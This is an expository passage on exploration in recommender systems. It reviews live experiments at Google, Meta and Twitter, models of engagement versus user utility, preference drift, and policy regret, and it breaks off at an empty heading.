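A platform could try to find out whether exploration increases engagement by running an A/B test, which gives a new system to a random group of users and compares them with a control group that keeps the old one. This comparison is biased against a new system that explores. If the treatment group discovers that C is excellent, its clicks enter the shared log, and the old system starts showing C to the control group too.

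Suppose 5% of users explore and lose 1% of their engagement, and what they discover raises everyone's engagement by 0.5%. The treatment group ends up 0.5% below where it started and the control group 0.5% above, so the test shows a loss of 1%. But engagement across the whole platform has risen by about 0.45%.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, designed experiments to avoid this problem on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Their main design split both the users and the videos. For example, 5% of users saw only one 5% sample of the videos, and another 5% of users saw only a different sample. They often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group, so that one video's success could not help the creator's other videos in the other group. Matching the two percentages also matters, because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each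 video would get about a twentieth of the trial showings it would get after a full launch, and the catalogue would hardly change.

The control group used the existing system, which had no explicit exploration. In the treatment group, the platform reserved some places in the feed for new videos and for older ones with few positive interactions. It picked videos similar to what the user had watched before, and the usual ranking model ordered them. Once a video had a set number of positive interactions, it could appear only in the unreserved places. The researchers counted only what happened after that point, so the reserved places could not directly inflate the results.

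| Positive interactions after the trial stage | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

This is the strongest evidence from a live system that showing mostly best guesses can overlook videos with a very large potential audience. If the trial showings had only helped minor videos, the increase would have shrunk at the higher thresholds, but it stayed at roughly 50%. The gap between the groups widened partly because creators in the treatment group produced more videos that went on to do well, so exploration can change which options exist as well as which ones the system finds.

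The counts don't show that users were better off, since the same amount of viewing could have spread over more videos. Su and colleagues studied this question in a separate four-week experiment, making the catalogue smaller instead of larger. They removed a fixed random share of the videos for each user in the treatment group. Different users lost different videos, so none disappeared from the platform. The retrieval models nominated extra candidates to replace the removed videos, so the ranking model had as many to choose from as before.

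Su and colleagues measured the number of daily users with satisfactory interactions, as predicted by a model of survey answers, not raw engagement. That number fell significantly for every size of cut, and the loss grew over the four weeks. Within the range they tested, the loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that reached an audience. They infer that a larger catalogue of successful videos would raise satisfaction, though they warn that the effect might level off.

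The inference is plausible, but a random cut removes a user's favourites along with videos nobody would miss. Losing those favourites could do more harm than the benefit of gaining an equal number of newly discovered videos. Neither experiment measured every step from trial showings to a larger catalogue to more satisfied users.

A six-week test of a *Neural Linear Bandit* came closer to measuring the effect on users directly. The ranking model predicted whether a user would finish each video, and the system used the neural network's last layer to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. It then ranked the candidate videos by Thompson sampling. The uncertainty was greater for newer and less popular videos, but about the same for active and inactive users.

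The researchers gave this system to 0.3% of traffic and compared it with a control group of the same size. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the age limit for "new", and users interacted positively with 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also increased steadily. In a separate test that split both users and videos, about 5% more videos passed the 100 and 1,000 marks within a week.

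The satisfaction result can't be due to a larger catalogue, because both groups in the six-week test shared all the videos and the test had too little traffic to change the catalogue much. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests and liked fresh videos. Whatever the cause, the gains from exploration seem to have outweighed its losses almost immediately, which is sooner than the theory requires. The system still explored only among videos that retrieval had nominated.

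### Separating the cost from the value of the data

Exploration affects engagement in two ways. Users who see unfamiliar videos may react less, and the model learns from their reactions. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-week test that separated these effects, using Personalized Interest Exploration on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service.

Their system looked for creators a user had never engaged with but who were linked to the user's favourites by other people's viewing habits. It removed creators of low-quality videos, chose among the rest with Thompson sampling, and filled about 6% of the user's impressions with videos from the chosen creators. The researchers trained two ranking models, one with the data from these impressions and one without. They removed some ordinary data from the first model's training set so that both models had the same amount.

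Users fell into four groups, depending on whether they saw exploratory videos and whether their model had learned from such videos. The table compares three of these groups with the fourth, for which neither was true. A user has a strong creator connection if they engaged with the same creator at least a set number of times within a set period.

| Group | Engagement | Strong creator connections |
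|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

Showing people exploratory videos with the old model lowered their engagement. The group with the data but no exploratory videos avoided that loss and still gained from other people's reactions to the videos.

A platform could use this difference by showing exploratory videos to only some users and giving everyone the improved model. If a tenth of users see those videos and the two effects simply add up, average engagement rises by 0.28% − 0.053%, or about 0.23%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because showing the videos to fewer users produces less data. The arrangement could also be unfair if the same people always see the exploratory videos.

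When everyone in a group got both, the effect on engagement over four weeks was too small to distinguish from zero, so a platform that cared only about engagement over that period would have had no clear reason to adopt the whole system. Mahajan and colleagues base their case for it on creator connections, which they found were strongly correlated with later engagement. That correlation may arise partly because enthusiastic users form more connections and also watch more, so it doesn't establish that new connections will increase later engagement.

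Su and colleagues at Google measured the value of exploratory data over a longer period. They trained one model on logs from users who received exploratory recommendations and another on logs from users who didn't, then used each model to serve a new group of users without further exploration. The model trained on exploratory data was less uncertain and led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage was still growing after three months. A four-week test like Facebook's may therefore capture most of the losses from exploration but only part of the gains.

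An older advertising test by Guo and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. For two weeks, Twitter ran a greedy model and an exploring, UCB-style model on 2% of traffic each, training each only on its own data. The exploring model served 2% more advertisements, but revenue did not change significantly, and the researchers saw no direct improvement in product metrics. They then tested both models on randomly served advertisements. The exploring model predicted clicks slightly better, ranking a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one 68.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the greedy model.

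Guo and colleagues expect better predictions to raise revenue eventually, but two weeks was too short to find out. Their earlier simulation was much more promising. In a dataset of 120 people and 300 advertisements, an exploring model with extra initial training got 129% more clicks than random selection, while epsilon-greedy with ordinary initial training got 94% more. Small simulations like this poorly predict what a company will earn, because a real advertising system also has auctions, prices and users who tire of seeing more advertisements.

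### Rewards that arrive late

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a later live test that dealt with this delay in podcast recommendations, where the aim is to find shows that a user will return to over the following two months. A platform that waits two months for each result learns very slowly and may keep recommending poor shows in the meantime. But if it uses an early signal such as the first click, it may favour shows that people try once and abandon.

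The algorithm updates its estimate of the two-month result as feedback on a user's early behaviour accumulates. The better the early signals predict the final reward, the lower the platform's regret while it waits. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the algorithm significantly outperformed methods that relied on short-term signals or waited for the full reward. The test supports exploring with a long-term goal, but it compared ways of measuring the reward, so it didn't measure how much of the gain came from exploration.

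Google tested language-model suggestions live in 2025 and 2026. Such systems choose promising subjects before the first showing, which can raise the probability $p$ that a trial succeeds. The platform then needs fewer later showings to make up for the engagement it loses by exploring.

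## Does engagement reveal that a newly shown option is better for users?

Once a platform has found video C and shown it to users, it still measures the result in clicks or viewing time. If C is the most useful video but draws fewer clicks than others, the platform will drop it, even if it has measured the click rate accurately.

### Popular and niche items

This can happen even when users always choose what is best for them, as Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show. In their model, the platform shows a user two items in each round, and the user picks one of them or neither. Popular items have the same base utility for everyone, which is 1 in the main example. Niche items are worth $(1-p)/p$ to a small share $p$ of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average utility is zero. If $p$ is 0.5%, one user in 200 values niche items at 199. Picking neither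 item has a base utility of zero, and random noise affects every choice. When the two items have base utilities $V_1$ and $V_2$, the probability of engagement and the user's expected utility are

$$\frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right).$$

With two popular items, users engage in 84.5% of rounds and get an average utility of 1.86. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, engagement falls to 75.5% and utility to 1.41 among users who dislike niche items. Users who love niche items engage almost every time and get a utility of 199. Averaged over all users, engagement falls by about 10% and utility rises by 29%. Because engagement counts every pick equally, however much the user gains from it, an engagement-maximising platform would reject the change even if its test were perfectly accurate.

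Besbes and colleagues prove that if the share $p$ of users who love niche items is small enough, even a platform that plans ahead maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. A user who loves niche items already engages in 84.5% of rounds, so discovering this taste can add at most 0.155 engagements per round, or 15.5 in total if the discount factor γ is 0.99. Showing a niche item once to anyone else loses 0.089 engagements. If $p$ is below about 0.57%, the expected gain from showing a niche item is smaller than the expected loss. The platform then never learns which users love niche items, because their choices between popular items don't reveal it.

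### Testing a niche item beside a popular one

The researchers propose an alternative policy, PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations), which works as follows:

1. Start with the belief that a new user loves niche items with probability $p$.
2. Show one popular item and one niche item.
3. Update the belief according to whether the user picked the niche item.
4. Continue in this way while the belief is at least $p$. If it drops below $p$, show two popular items from then on.

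When $p$ is tiny, users who love niche items pick them almost every time, while other users pick them with probability 0.09, so one round without a niche pick is enough to end the trial. For users without the taste, the trial lasts about 1.1 rounds on average, and the platform loses about 0.1 engagements per user over the whole trial.

The trial reduces engagement only a little because a user who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one. If the feed had room for only one item, engagement in the trial round would fall from 73% to 27% under the same choice model, about five times the loss when both items are shown.

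The table compares PEAR with a policy that shows only popular items:

| Discount factor γ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As γ approaches 1, PEAR's engagement approaches the maximum, and its utility approaches that of a platform with full information about users' tastes from the start. A platform that values future engagement almost as much as current engagement could therefore use PEAR to increase utility greatly while losing almost no engagement, but if it strictly maximises engagement, it still won't choose PEAR. PEAR doesn't measure utility either. It explores because its designers assumed that a few users gain a great deal from niche items.

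The size of the gain depends heavily on that assumption. The figures describe the limit as $p$ approaches zero, and in this model a niche item is worth more to the users who love it when those users are rarer. At one user in 1,000, each niche item is worth 999 to that user. If it were worth 10, the average gain in utility would be about 0.4% instead of 54%. The trial leaves the other 999 users slightly worse off.

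The model also assumes that the platform knows how tastes are distributed and that there is only one niche type. With 1,000 niche types, trying each in turn would take about 1,100 rounds per user. Besbes and colleagues left that case to future work, but they relaxed the assumption about what the platform knows. In simulations, they tested a policy that shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type that the user picked more often. When few users valued niche items, this policy also gave up very little engagement for a large gain in utility, provided the platform was patient.

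### When longer sessions are worse for users

Users in that model pick whatever gives them the most utility, so a click at least shows that they preferred the item to the alternatives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest would have preferred the host to take the bowl away.

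In their model, a user scrolls through a stream of items. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to each item, while a reflective "system 2" knows what the user wants on the whole. Each item has an average value $\bar v$ to system 2 and takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability $q$. The content's *moreishness*, written here as $m$, is the probability that system 1 makes the user continue to the next item whether or not system 2 wants to.

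A visit has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the user gains $\bar v-W$ from each. By the second phase the user has had enough, but system 1 continues for another $m/(1-m)$ items on average, each of which costs the user $W$. The expected length and utility of a visit are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{m}{1-m},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{mW}{1-m}.$$

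If the expected utility would be negative, the user stays away. Setting $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$ gives these results:

| Moreishness $m$ | Continued interest $q$ | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two kinds of content both produce visits of ten items, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. A platform that sees only the length of visits can't tell them apart, even if its sole aim is to make users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility, and the user abruptly quits if the content becomes any more moreish.

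Better exploration can then make users worse off. If the platform has only the first four kinds of content, an algorithm with sublinear regret will find the fourth and show it almost all the time. A greedy algorithm that kept showing the first would give users a utility of 5 per visit.

The qualities that make content moreish may also make it more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad for users. Suppose $\bar v=2+m$, where $m$ is moreishness, and $q$ stays at 0.8. Utility then increases until $m$ is about 0.55, where a visit lasts 6.2 items and has a utility of 6.5. Beyond that point, utility falls while engagement continues to rise, until visits last 14.5 items and have zero utility. Whether a rise in engagement means users are better off depends on how moreish the platform's content was to begin with, which the length of visits doesn't reveal.

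The model counts only system 2's wishes as the user's real preferences. It also keeps those preferences fixed, whereas addictive content may change them.

### Can users steer the system themselves?

A user who knows that the feed responds to engagement could refuse tempting content on purpose. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth doing. In one example, a user wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. The user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive system 1 decides for how long. Because the singer holds the user's attention longer, the platform recommends the singer unless it infers that this user will often refuse.

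Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Let $r(b)$ be the reward from calm music and $r(a)$ the smaller reward from the singer. If other users' behaviour favours the singer strongly enough, refusing is worthwhile only for a user who plans over more than

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

interactions. For rewards of 1 and 0.9, the user has to look at least ten interactions ahead. Less patient users accept the singer every time, and the platform continues to recommend what they would rather not hear.

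A button that lets the user signal disinterest, at a small penalty to the user, can shorten this horizon. If the singer holds attention twice as long as calm music and the penalty for pressing the button is 0.05, the horizon in this example falls from ten interactions to six. The user can signal a preference for calm music without refusing the singer completely.

Shirali assumes that users know the reward from each kind of content. Someone who has never seen a boiler-repair video can refuse comedy, but can't know which other content to wait for. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. Most of the platforms said that no more than a few percent of users adjust ranking controls other than choosing whom to follow. Signals from these few users can still help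 others. When Facebook used such signals in 2022 to predict which posts people would dislike, a survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%.

### What people on Twitter said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its content, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

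Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the chronological ones. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. They rated its tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted overall, but it was misleading for political content.

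The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one. Most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, so ranking by stated preferences might reinforce people's existing views. This part of the study was exploratory, and each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, all from the two original timelines. It therefore couldn't show whether users would have preferred tweets that both timelines left out.

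Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch in data from 715 X users in autumn 2024. They compared users' stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed somewhat matched their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified.

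Replies may explain part of this. Posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People sometimes reply because they object to a post, and Twitter's published 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. This explanation is not proven, because the engagement data came from only 149 participants and the study did not vary the weights. A replication also found slightly positive alignment for Republicans.

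### Field tests of other rankings

Changing what the ranking rewards does not reliably improve users' experience. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 participants to the normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives favoured constructive posts, while others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

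Across the five alternative rankings, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was evidently not maximising time on the site. Yet participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, and their well-being did not detectably change. Reported experience worsened most under two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that some of the added posts were unpleasant to read or replaced posts that users valued.

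The experiment tested rankings that aimed to benefit society rather than to give each user what they value most. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 participants each chose a value important to them and compared their normal Twitter ranking with one based on that value. The researchers reordered posts from each participant's existing "For You" feed, so neither version could include a post that the engagement-based system had left out.

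### Surveys and return visits

Platforms can use rewards other than clicks, such as people's answers about whether a video was worth their time, or the number of users still visiting months later. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items. These surveys can separate content people value from content they merely find hard to ignore.

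Because only a small fraction of users see a survey, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Averaging over many showings removes random errors but not consistent ones, such as a tendency to underrate instructional videos. Su and colleagues used a model of survey answers to count satisfied users in their exploration experiments. People may also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world, so the choice of question can determine which posts rank highest.

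Surveys about the whole service come closer to measuring how much good it does, but changes in ranking barely affect the answers. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change intended to promote meaningful interaction, and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on such broad measures are typically below 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A large platform can collect that many to compare two ranking systems, but not to evaluate every video in its catalogue.

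Return visits are easier to record and can reveal harm that clicks miss. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active at first, with about 0.4% more impressions after a month, but less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

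People may return to a service that does them little good. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users keep visiting as long as they expect any positive utility, so content worth 5 per visit and content worth 1 produce the same retention. If the value of people's time elsewhere varied from day to day, they would return more often to the better content, and retention would be a more useful signal. Retention would still understate the value of help that people need only once. Someone who repairs an old boiler using video C may have no reason to come back until the boiler breaks again, so a platform that rewards return visits could drop C because it worked.

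## What if showing an option changes what users want?

The guarantees for UCB and similar algorithms assume that users' preferences don't change over time. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. They paid crowdworkers to read 50 comics and rate each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family strip, an office strip, a gag series, and political cartoons by one conservative and one liberal cartoonist.

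One group of 40 people saw the five series in rotation. Another group of 38 saw ten comics from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so if preferences were stationary, each series should have had about the same average rating in both groups.

The liberal cartoons averaged 0.57 points higher in rotation (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84). The conservative cartoons averaged 0.45 points higher and the family strip 0.29, while the differences for the other two series were not statistically significant. These differences appeared in sessions of less than half an hour.

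The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest, because Leqi and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual ratings. Each person gave ten ratings per series, and one person's ratings tend to be alike. They also found that daily comic readers rated all five series higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated all five higher in rotation. With only 16 or 17 daily readers in each group, a few generous raters could account for much of that pattern.

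The design also makes it hard to separate boredom with a series from tiredness. In the block order, all the comics from one series fall in the same part of the session, so a series near the end may get low ratings from tired readers who haven't lost interest in it. The two problems need different remedies because boredom with a series depends on what the system showed people, while tiredness would set in whatever they read.

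### Preferences that drift anyway

Some preferences change for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as when a football season ends or someone buys a house with an old boiler. Earlier estimates then become misleading, and a system that has nearly stopped exploring may take a very long time to detect the change.

Suppose a feed again uses Robbins's rule to choose between two videos, with forced visits at numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million visits, it has shown the worse video about 1,000 times. If that video's click rate then rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the leader's stays at 0.6, the improved video needs about 1,000 more showings to bring its average up to 0.6, because the feed averages over all past showings. The 2,000th forced visit comes at visit four million. By then the feed has lost 0.1 clicks per visit for three million visits, or about 300,000 clicks.

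The feed would recover much faster if it averaged only the latest 1,000 showings of each video and explored in one visit out of twenty. The improved video would then get the 500 new showings it needs in about 20,000 visits, at a loss of about 2,000 clicks. If preferences drift, the feed can never stop exploring, because its earlier results go out of date. A fixed exploration rate looked wasteful under stationary preferences because the feed kept repeating tests whose results still held.

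How much regret this causes depends on how much preferences change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), among others, limit the total change with a *variation budget*:

$$V\ge\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\big|\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)\big|,$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of option $a$ in round $t$. Suppose the feed restarts UCB every $B$ rounds, and we measure regret against whichever option is best at each moment. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB loses at most $\sqrt{KB}$ in each of the $T/B$ periods. Changes within a period can also make its estimates wrong, which adds at most about $BV$ in total. The sum is

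$$\frac{T}{B}\sqrt{KB}+BV,$$

and the best choice of $B$ makes it of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the budget stays fixed as T grows, this is sublinear. But if preferences keep changing at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. For two videos and a change of 0.1 every 10,000 visits, it is about 0.027 clicks per visit, however long the feed runs.

Each restart also discards estimates that are still accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that this is wasteful because most drift is partial. A chatbot user who starts to prefer detailed answers over concise ones probably still wants them to be accurate.

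Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that no fixed level of exploration is best both when preferences are stable and when they shift. Their method explores more for users whose reactions it has recently predicted badly. It also records how uncertain its predictions are along 128 learned features. When a prediction is worse than usual for a user, it raises the uncertainty only along the features of the option it showed. If 5 of the 128 features have changed and all are about equally uncertain, raising the uncertainty along all 128 would add about 25 times as much uncertainty for the same effect on those five.

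The researchers tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models. For each prompt, the system chose one of four responses and learned only that response's rating. To simulate drift, the researchers inverted all the ratings from half the users. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.641 for PEARL, 0.601 for a greedy policy that kept learning, and 0.560 for the best method that used only recent data. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.541, about the same as random choice. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy policy scored 0.684.

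Inverting ratings is a favourable test for a method that relies on prediction errors, because responses that a user liked suddenly get low ratings. In the two-video example, the change affects a video that the feed rarely shows. The leader's click rate is still 0.6, so the feed's predictions about it are as accurate as before, and nothing would prompt PEARL to explore more.

### Changes that the system causes

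With drift, the feed can learn an option's current value by showing it. This no longer works when earlier recommendations have changed that value.

Suppose a feed chooses between clickbait and quality videos for one user. On the first visit, clickbait earns a reward of 0.7 and a quality video earns 0.5. If the feed shows clickbait, the user becomes cynical, and every option earns 0.2 from then on. If the feed shows only quality videos, they earn 0.5 on every visit.

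Over 1,000 visits, a feed that always shows clickbait earns 0.7 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.5, and one that always shows quality videos earns 500. Yet the first feed has no regret by the standard definition. When rewards depend on history, that definition becomes

$$\max_y\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)-r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a_t)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, given everything the system has shown so far. The comparison replaces the option in each round with $y$, but keeps the history that the system created. After the first visit that history includes clickbait, so both options earn 0.2 and the feed appears to lose nothing.

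Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison describes something impossible. The user reacts to one sequence of options while the system somehow shows another. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the system's rewards with what it would have earned by showing $y$ from the start:

$$\max_y\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(y,\dots,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

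For the clickbait feed, policy regret is 500 − 200.5 = 299.5, or about 0.3 per visit. When rewards don't depend on history, the two definitions give the same value.

Further exploration would not correct the feed's mistake. If the feed showed quality videos a hundred times after visit 500, it would measure their reward as 0.2, which would be accurate for this user by then. The reward would have been 0.5 under a different viewing history, which the feed can no longer create.

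A harmful system can even score well on standard regret. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an option that, once shown, reduces the reward from every option to zero. The algorithm keeps showing that option, yet its regret hardly grows because it has made all the alternatives equally bad.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret

Arora and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the whole history, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The proof takes only a few lines:

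1. Take any algorithm, and pick an option $y$ that it shows first with some probability $p>0$.
2. Imagine a user for whom every option earns 0 from the second round onwards if the first option was $y$, and 1 if it was anything else.
3. A policy that always shows some other option earns 1 in every later round. The algorithm earns an average of $1-p$, so its policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, which is linear.

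Standard regret is zero for this user because all options earn the same in any given round. The algorithm's later choices make no difference, however much it explores.

With a large catalogue, $p$ may be tiny, but a small change to the example makes the loss much larger. Among $K$ options, at least one has a probability of at most $1/K$ of coming first. If later rewards are 1 when that option came first and 0 otherwise, the algorithm loses at least $1-1/K$ per round on average, which is almost all the available reward when there are a thousand options.

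The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible way users might change, but few people's tastes depend entirely on the first video they see. The theorem also treats all rounds as a single history, whereas a platform with many users gets a new first visit with each person who joins. It can show clickbait to some users and quality videos to others, then compare the groups over a long period. Facebook's two-year test of its quality measures was a comparison of this kind.

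In the clickbait example, a one-visit test would favour clickbait by 0.7 to 0.5, while a long test would favour quality videos by 0.5 to about 0.2. The users in the clickbait group would be permanently worse off. The comparison also assumes that one person's history doesn't affect how other people react, or who joins and leaves.

### Holding each option for a block of visits

The situation is better if users eventually forget. Arora and colleagues say that rewards have *bounded memory* if they depend only on the current option and the previous $m$ options. A reversible version of the clickbait example has a memory of one visit:

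| Shown on the previous visit | Reward for clickbait now | Reward for quality now |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.2 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Clickbait earns 0.2 more than quality on the current visit, whatever the feed showed last. An algorithm that compares options by what they earn on a single visit will therefore tend to settle on clickbait and earn 0.2 per visit, although it could earn 0.5 by always showing quality.

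Now suppose the feed shows the same kind of video for ten visits in a row. A block of quality videos after clickbait earns 0 once and 0.5 nine times, an average of 0.45. A block of clickbait after quality videos earns 0.7 once and 0.2 nine times, an average of 0.25. The block averages correctly rank quality videos above clickbait.

Arora and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks an option, the system shows it for τ rounds, and the algorithm receives the average reward as if the block were a single round. If τ is greater than $m$, only the first $m$ rounds of each block can reflect earlier choices. Policy regret is then at most

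$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau,$$

where $R(J)$ is the algorithm's standard regret bound over $J$ rounds. The first term grows with τ because longer blocks give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. The second shrinks because longer blocks waste a smaller share of their rounds on the effects of earlier choices.

The researchers apply the method to EXP3, an algorithm that picks options at random from a distribution it keeps updating. Its standard regret is of order $\sqrt{J}$ even when rewards change in response to its choices. With blocks of order $T^{1/3}$, policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. The block length can be chosen without knowing the length of users' memory, $m$, as long as $T$ is large enough for the blocks to be longer than $m$.

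The "large enough" condition is a serious restriction for a feed. With two options and a memory of ten visits, the main term of the bound is about 235,000 for a million visits, or 0.23 per visit, and it falls to about 0.023 per visit for a billion visits. But one person might visit a feed only 1,000 times, and the bound is then about 2,300, which is more than the total reward available. A platform would have to combine evidence from many people for the method to be useful.

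No algorithm can improve the rate in general. Dekel and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ in 2014, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), which also proves that low policy regret and low standard regret can be incompatible.

The table above is a simple case. The feed has to show quality videos almost every time to earn close to 0.5 per visit. Its standard regret is then about 0.2 per visit, because clickbait would have earned 0.7 on each visit. It can keep standard regret low only by showing clickbait almost every time, which gives it a policy regret of about 0.3 per visit. A platform that evaluates its feed visit by visit would therefore reject the policy of showing quality videos, even though that policy earns more over time.

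In the repeated games that the 2018 paper later studies, this conflict disappears if both players use low-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that a few recent moves have little effect on their choices. This is reassuring when two algorithms trade with each other, but there is less reason to expect people scrolling through a feed to behave this way.

### Satiation and acquired tastes

Boredom is a milder kind of change, since it often passes. Leqi and colleagues describe several models of it. In some, such as the "rotting bandits" of Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), an option's reward depends on how many times the system has shown it. In others, including Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica's "recharging bandits" (2018), it depends on how long ago the system last showed the option, so the reward can recover after a rest. In an earlier model by Leqi and others (2021), satiation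 is subject to random disturbances, and the system has to learn how it changes over time.

When users regain interest in an option after a break from it, the best policy may be a schedule. Suppose comedy earns 0.6 after at least one visit without it and 0.2 if the feed repeats it immediately, while news always earns 0.35. Always showing comedy earns 0.2 per visit in the long run, while alternating between comedy and news earns (0.6 + 0.35)/2 = 0.475.

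A feed that always shows news has no policy regret, because no other single option would have done better, but it averages 0.125 less per visit than one that alternates. Testing in blocks doesn't help, because ten comedies in a row average 0.24, so the feed would still choose news. Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend their method to compare the system with sequences that switch options a fixed number of times, but alternating means switching on every visit.

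The feed can find this schedule if it treats the previous video as part of the context. It then learns that comedy does better after news and news after comedy. The same approach fails in the clickbait example, because clickbait does better on the current visit in both contexts. There the system has to account for how each choice affects later visits, which is the problem reinforcement learning addresses.

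Tastes can also grow with exposure. Leqi and colleagues give the example of listeners who come to like a genre of music by hearing more of it. Suppose opera earns 0.2 at first, and 0.8 from the tenth consecutive showing onwards. UCB tends to spread out its trials of an option that looks poor, so it may never show opera ten times in a row. Its estimate of 0.2 would then be correct for every showing it made. A block of 50 showings would average about 0.69, showing that the listener can come to enjoy opera, although opera would look like a poor choice for the first nine.

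### When past choices shape future ones

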